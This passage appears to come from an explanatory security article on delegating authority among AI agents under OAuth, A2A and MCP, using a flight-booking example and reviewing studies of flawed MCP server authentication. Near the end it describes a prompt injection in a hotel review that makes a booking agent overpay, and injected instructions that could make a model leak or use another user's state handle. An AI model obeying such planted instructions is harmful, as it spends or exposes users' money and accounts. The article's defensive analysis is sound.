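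The attack depends on an agent asking for a reusable credential. If the bank approved one payment to one payee, an attacker could do little with a copy of that approval.

### A token for each step

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the original user and the delegation chain. One format they suggest is OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard that lets an agent trade a token it has received for a new one aimed at the next agent. They would also restrict each credential to one audience and one holder. For the $600 flight, the two tokens might contain:

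| Field | Token for the booking agent | Token for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | traveller-482 | traveller-482 |
| Acting agent (`act`) | Travel agent | Booking agent, after the travel agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | Booking agent | Payment agent |
| Permissions (`scope`) | Book flights, charge payments | Charge payments |
| Spending limit | $600 | $600 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | In 10 minutes | In 2 minutes |
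| Holder's key (`cnf`) | Travel agent's | Booking agent's |

The spending limit is an addition to the proposal. OAuth scopes are only labels, so specifying the amount requires a structured field, which a separate OAuth extension can supply.

The exchange would work as follows:

1. The traveller logs in at the authorization server and approves a flight for up to $600. The server gives the travel agent the first token.
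2. The travel agent sends this token with the task. The booking agent checks the server's signature, the audience, the expiry time, and whether the sender holds the right key.
3. The booking agent finds a fare. It sends the first token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the payment agent.
4. The server confirms that the first token was meant for the booking agent and that the new permissions are no broader. It then issues the second token.
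5. The payment agent runs the same checks on the second token and compares the charge with the limit.

If the booking agent now asks for $900, the payment agent can refuse. Each field also stops a particular kind of theft or misuse:

| Protection | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Signed names of the user and acting agent | The booking agent substituting another traveller's name | Someone stealing the token |
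| One audience | The payment agent, or an intruder there, using the token at another service | Reuse at the payment agent |
| Narrower permissions | A thief using the second token to book flights | Unwanted charges |
| Short lifetime | Someone using a token they find in yesterday's log | Use within two minutes |
| Sender constraint | Use by a thief who copied the token but not the private key | Use by an intruder who controls the agent |

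Agents can prove that they hold the right key in two common ways. With DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the agent signs a short statement for each request that includes the request's address, the time and a one-time identifier. With mutual TLS, the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the receiving agent compares it with the certificate on the connection. DPoP is often easier to use when a company's proxy handles the encrypted connection, because the agent behind the proxy doesn't see the certificate directly.

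Neither method would reliably protect an agent with malicious code in its process, such as the code in the November release of Microsoft's library. That code might steal the private key or have the agent sign.

The same restrictions would defeat the credential theft described above, because only the payment agent could use the bank's credential, even if the booking agent copied it. For this to work, the bank must be able to reliably tell which agent made the request and which key that agent holds. That's why Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to require signed information about the chain whenever an agent asks for authorization.

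Even with all these fields, the booking agent might charge $600 twice before the token expires, so the payment agent has to record what it has charged under each approval, including charges made with a second token from the same approval. The three companies also need to trust the same authorization server, or have servers that recognize one another's tokens. This is fairly easy to arrange inside one company, but companies with no prior relationship whose agents meet through an agent card have no such arrangement.

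### Why an agent shouldn't forward the token it received

A developer could avoid the exchange by having the booking agent send the travel agent's token straight to the payment agent. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this for MCP servers. A server that calls another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

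Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons not to forward tokens, and they apply to the travel example. The payment agent would have to ignore the forwarded token's audience to accept it, so it might also accept a token stolen from a less secure service. The travel agent could use its own copy of the token to call the payment agent directly, avoiding any fraud checks or rate limits at the booking company. The payment company's logs might also show the travel agent as the sender of a request that the booking agent sent, which would mislead anyone investigating a disputed charge.

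Sender constraint helps enforce the rule. The booking agent doesn't have the travel agent's private key, so a payment agent that checks for proof that the sender holds that key will reject the forwarded token.

An intermediary can also expose a user's account without forwarding anything. Suppose an MCP server connects many AI applications to a calendar service using the same client ID for all of them. A traveller approves access once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker registers a new application with the MCP server and sends the traveller a link. When the traveller clicks it, the calendar service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The MCP server then sends the attacker an authorization code, a short-lived code that an application exchanges for a token.

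The traveller approved the MCP server but never approved the attacker's application. To prevent this, the guide calls for the MCP server to ask users for consent to each application before sending them to the calendar service. The consent page must name the application, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the result.

### Authentication on real MCP servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how servers handle authentication in practice. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 candidates. They then sent each one an MCP handshake and identified 7,973 live servers. They manually checked 100 of these and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

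| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

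For closer testing, the team chose OAuth servers that let applications register automatically. They found 1,118, and 119 remained after they removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, and servers behind company access controls. They connected with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic, altered selected requests, and confirmed each flaw by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's account.

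All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The paper gives a total of 325, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The five most common types, counting a tie for fifth place, were:

| Flaw | Servers affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any return address | 114 (95.8%) | An attacker can receive the code if a user approves |
| The server accepts requests with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 (68.1%) | A thief who intercepts a code may be able to exchange it |
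| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 (60.5%) | The user can't see where the code will go |
| The server accepts an altered return address | 28 (23.5%) | The code may go to an attacker |
| The server accepts an unregistered application's ID | 12 (10.1%) | An attacker can pose as a familiar application |
| The server requires PKCE but doesn't use it with the next service | 12 (10.1%) | The second login has weaker protection |

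PKCE prevents a thief from using an intercepted code, because exchanging the code also requires a secret that the application creates. The application sends a value derived from the secret at the start of the login and reveals the secret itself only when it exchanges the code.

The 95.8% figure applies only to servers that allow automatic registration, and the attack usually requires a user to follow a link and approve the request. OAuth flaws also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. MCP servers did worse on PKCE, but the two studies chose their samples differently. The researchers' reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so some of the new findings were clearly serious.

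Of the 119 servers, 81 also acted as intermediaries, logging in to another service on the user's behalf. The researchers found flaws specific to this second login in 18 servers. In seven, an attacker could alter a return address in the data passed between the two logins.

None of the study's nine flaw types covers what a server does with a token after receiving it, such as checking its audience or forwarding it. The study therefore does not measure how often the protections that matter most in a chain of agents fail. Related work suggests that this rate could be high. According to Zhou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls, regardless of who is calling. The user's identity is then lost inside a single server.

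### What MCP changed in July 2026

The July revision addresses some of these weaknesses. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists three important changes to authorization.

Clients must now check which authorization server sent a response. This defends against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one of a client's authorization servers tricks the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The client records the name of the server it expects and compares it with the name in the response before exchanging the code. But servers are only advised (SHOULD) to include their names. If a server leaves out its name and hasn't announced that it will include it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

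Clients must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. If an MCP server switches authorization servers, the client must register with the new one instead of reusing its old credentials.

Finally, the revision discourages automatic registration, the source of the most common flaw in the study. Instead, a client identifies itself with the web address of a file that describes it, and the authorization server fetches the file. This ties the client's identity to a domain, but it can't show which program on a user's computer is waiting for the code, so another program on that computer could present a well-known application's file as its own. Fetching an address supplied by a stranger also creates a new risk of server-side request forgery. Automatic registration will keep working for at least twelve months.

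Authorization is still optional in MCP. Since June 2025, servers that use the standard scheme have had to check each token's audience. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes communication, rather than authorization, as the revision's biggest change.

The list of standards behind MCP's authorization scheme includes neither token exchange nor DPoP. A server in the middle of a chain needs a new token, but the core specification therefore doesn't define how that token should name the original user and every agent involved.

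Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension, partly solves the problem by moving consent to an organization's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' logins. An employer can then decide centrally which applications may use which services. This helps employees more than it helps a traveller whose request passes through three unrelated companies. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, an analysis by the security vendor SlashID, describes four gaps that remain under this arrangement even though "every token is valid".

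### Whether the revision moves security to developers

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Kale is mainly concerned about the end of sessions. An MCP server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can now give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model sends back in later tool calls. Kale warns that whoever has a handle has a valid credential, and that an injected instruction could make a model reveal or use someone else's handle.

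Backslash Security, a security vendor, similarly describes old sessions as bound to a network address, a TLS connection or a user, and the new handles as having no built-in binding.

The earlier rules don't support that contrast. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guide already said that servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication and SHOULD bind each session to a user. Developers therefore had to create the binding themselves, and some didn't. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that the official Python SDK looked up sessions by identifier alone. The SDK didn't check whether the caller had created the session, so any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

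The current guide has almost the same two rules for handles. Servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication, and they SHOULD bind each handle to its user. A server that follows both rules will reject a stolen handle. Kale's warning is accurate for servers without a login, which can check only the handle. For those servers, Alexander recommends long random handles that expire, but anyone who obtains one can still use it until then.

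The change also affects fewer servers than the argument implies. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, classified with the help of a language model. About 90% never referred to session identifiers in their own code, 2.5% used them to store application data, and 0.5% tied login data to them.

Handles can leak in more places than session identifiers, which traveled in a web header that never reached the model. Handles appear in conversations, chat logs and instructions to other agents. Alexander describes this as greater exposure rather than a new kind of vulnerability. In a May post, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) acknowledges that the design "puts more responsibility on tool authors", who have to restrict, check and expire their handles.

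A smaller change of the same kind occurred in Model Context Protocol. The protocol used to supply an identifier for each request in which a server sent a user to a web page, for example to log in. Servers that need an identifier must now create their own.

The revision does make one part of central enforcement easier. Each request now includes its method and tool name in its HTTP headers, so a company's gateway can block a dangerous tool without reading the whole message. The gateway can't determine from those headers whether a user is entitled to use a handle, so the server's own code has to check who owns the basket.

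### Proposals for delegation between companies

Researchers disagree about how much new technology delegation needs, and some would extend OAuth. According to Zhou and colleagues, South and colleagues proposed adding credentials for agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect, its companion standard for logins, so that auditors could trace each delegation. Zhou and colleagues also report that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, still considers delegation through several agents and reducing permissions at each step to be unsolved problems. These are the two main functions of the sample tokens above.

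Prakash proposed another protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, after observing that many MCP servers had no authentication. In 2025, Louck, Stulman and Dvir published a proposal focused on sensitive data in A2A. Lotfi and colleagues say it addresses privacy gaps over a token's lifetime but not broader structural weaknesses. Their own proposal has passed a check in a formal model, but they leave its compatibility with existing SDKs to future work.

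Budzyn and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange published the most ambitious design in October 2026. Each agent has an identifier that its operator controls, and a trusted issuer gives it a signed credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends. A shared ledger, open only to approved organizations, records public keys and revoked credentials, while the credentials themselves stay with the agents.

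The design also protects messages from intermediaries, which mutual TLS doesn't do. The travel agent would seal the traveller's instruction in a signed envelope. The payment agent could then check that the $600 limit came from the travel agent, without contacting an authorization server at each step.

The design can optionally use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The booking agent could prove that a request fits the approved policy without disclosing the rest of the itinerary.

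Budzyn and colleagues present an architecture rather than results from a working system, and they expect practical problems. The proofs take a lot of computing power to create, and the envelope grows as each agent adds its own. An agent might also open a new connection in the short time before the ledger records that its credentials are no longer valid. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious result can pass if it follows the encoded rules, because a valid proof shows only that a message follows those rules.

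The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is doing more immediate work on attacks against the existing standard. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Würtele, 2026), a July draft, adds audience injection to the official security advice. In this attack, a malicious authorization server gets a client to sign a login statement that also works at an honest server, where the attacker can then impersonate the client. This matters for delegation because an agent that works with many companies may have to deal with many authorization servers, any of which could be hostile. The draft improves OAuth's security advice but doesn't define a shared record of delegation.

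### When an agent with valid authority has been persuaded

Even if the three companies adopt every protection in the sample tokens, the booking agent could read a hotel review containing an injected instruction to buy the most expensive fare below the traveller's limit. If the agent obeys, its token still names the right traveller and audience, and the agent signs the request with its own key, so the payment agent approves a $599 charge for a seat that another airline sells for $450.

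No credential has been stolen or forged. As in the Google ADK repository, the account is genuine but the instruction comes from a stranger.

Giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, known as least privilege, limits the damage. The traveller in this example loses $149 instead of everything in the account. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and asking for more when the agent needs them.

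Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's permissions can build up over time. A client that needs another permission requests it together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that reads calendars in January, books flights in March and sends payments in June could end up with one token for all three. If a server doesn't specify which permissions an operation needs, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. Operators can avoid this build-up by using separate tokens for separate tasks and letting each one expire.

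Per-action authorization is stricter because ordinary code checks each action as well as the token. Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. A token might allow the agent to make payments, while the code also checks that the payee is an airline, that the dates match the trip, and that the traveller hasn't already paid. These checks would stop a payment to an attacker's account, but they would allow the $599 fare unless someone had written a rule to compare prices.

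A person can make judgments that are hard to write as rules. Under the July revision, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can answer a tool call by asking for confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase says in MCP's release announcement that it plans to ask for confirmation this way before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data.

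But the server receives the answer from the client, and the answer alone doesn't prove that a person gave it. The client's developers have to make sure the model can't answer for the user. Unit 42 suggests using a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone, which is safer for large payments.

Users also need enough information to decide whether to approve a request. In the credential theft described earlier, the traveller approves a request without knowing which company made it. Similarly, most of the consent pages that Zhou and colleagues tested didn't show where the authorization code would go.

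People who get many requests in a day may accept them all without reviewing them properly, even when the requests are clear. Budzyn and colleagues warn of this alert fatigue, but they cite earlier work for it and didn't measure it in agent systems. MCP's guide warns that users may also reject a page that lists too many permissions, even if the task is legitimate.

Operators can reduce approval fatigue by asking users for fewer, broader decisions and enforcing them in code. A trip with one flight, two hotels, four train journeys and six restaurant reservations would require 13 approvals if the agent asked about every booking. The traveller could instead approve the dates, the types of purchase and a $2,000 budget up front. The agent would then ask only about exceptions, such as a new payee or a charge that would exceed the budget. Each request would show the amount, the payee and the requesting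 agent.
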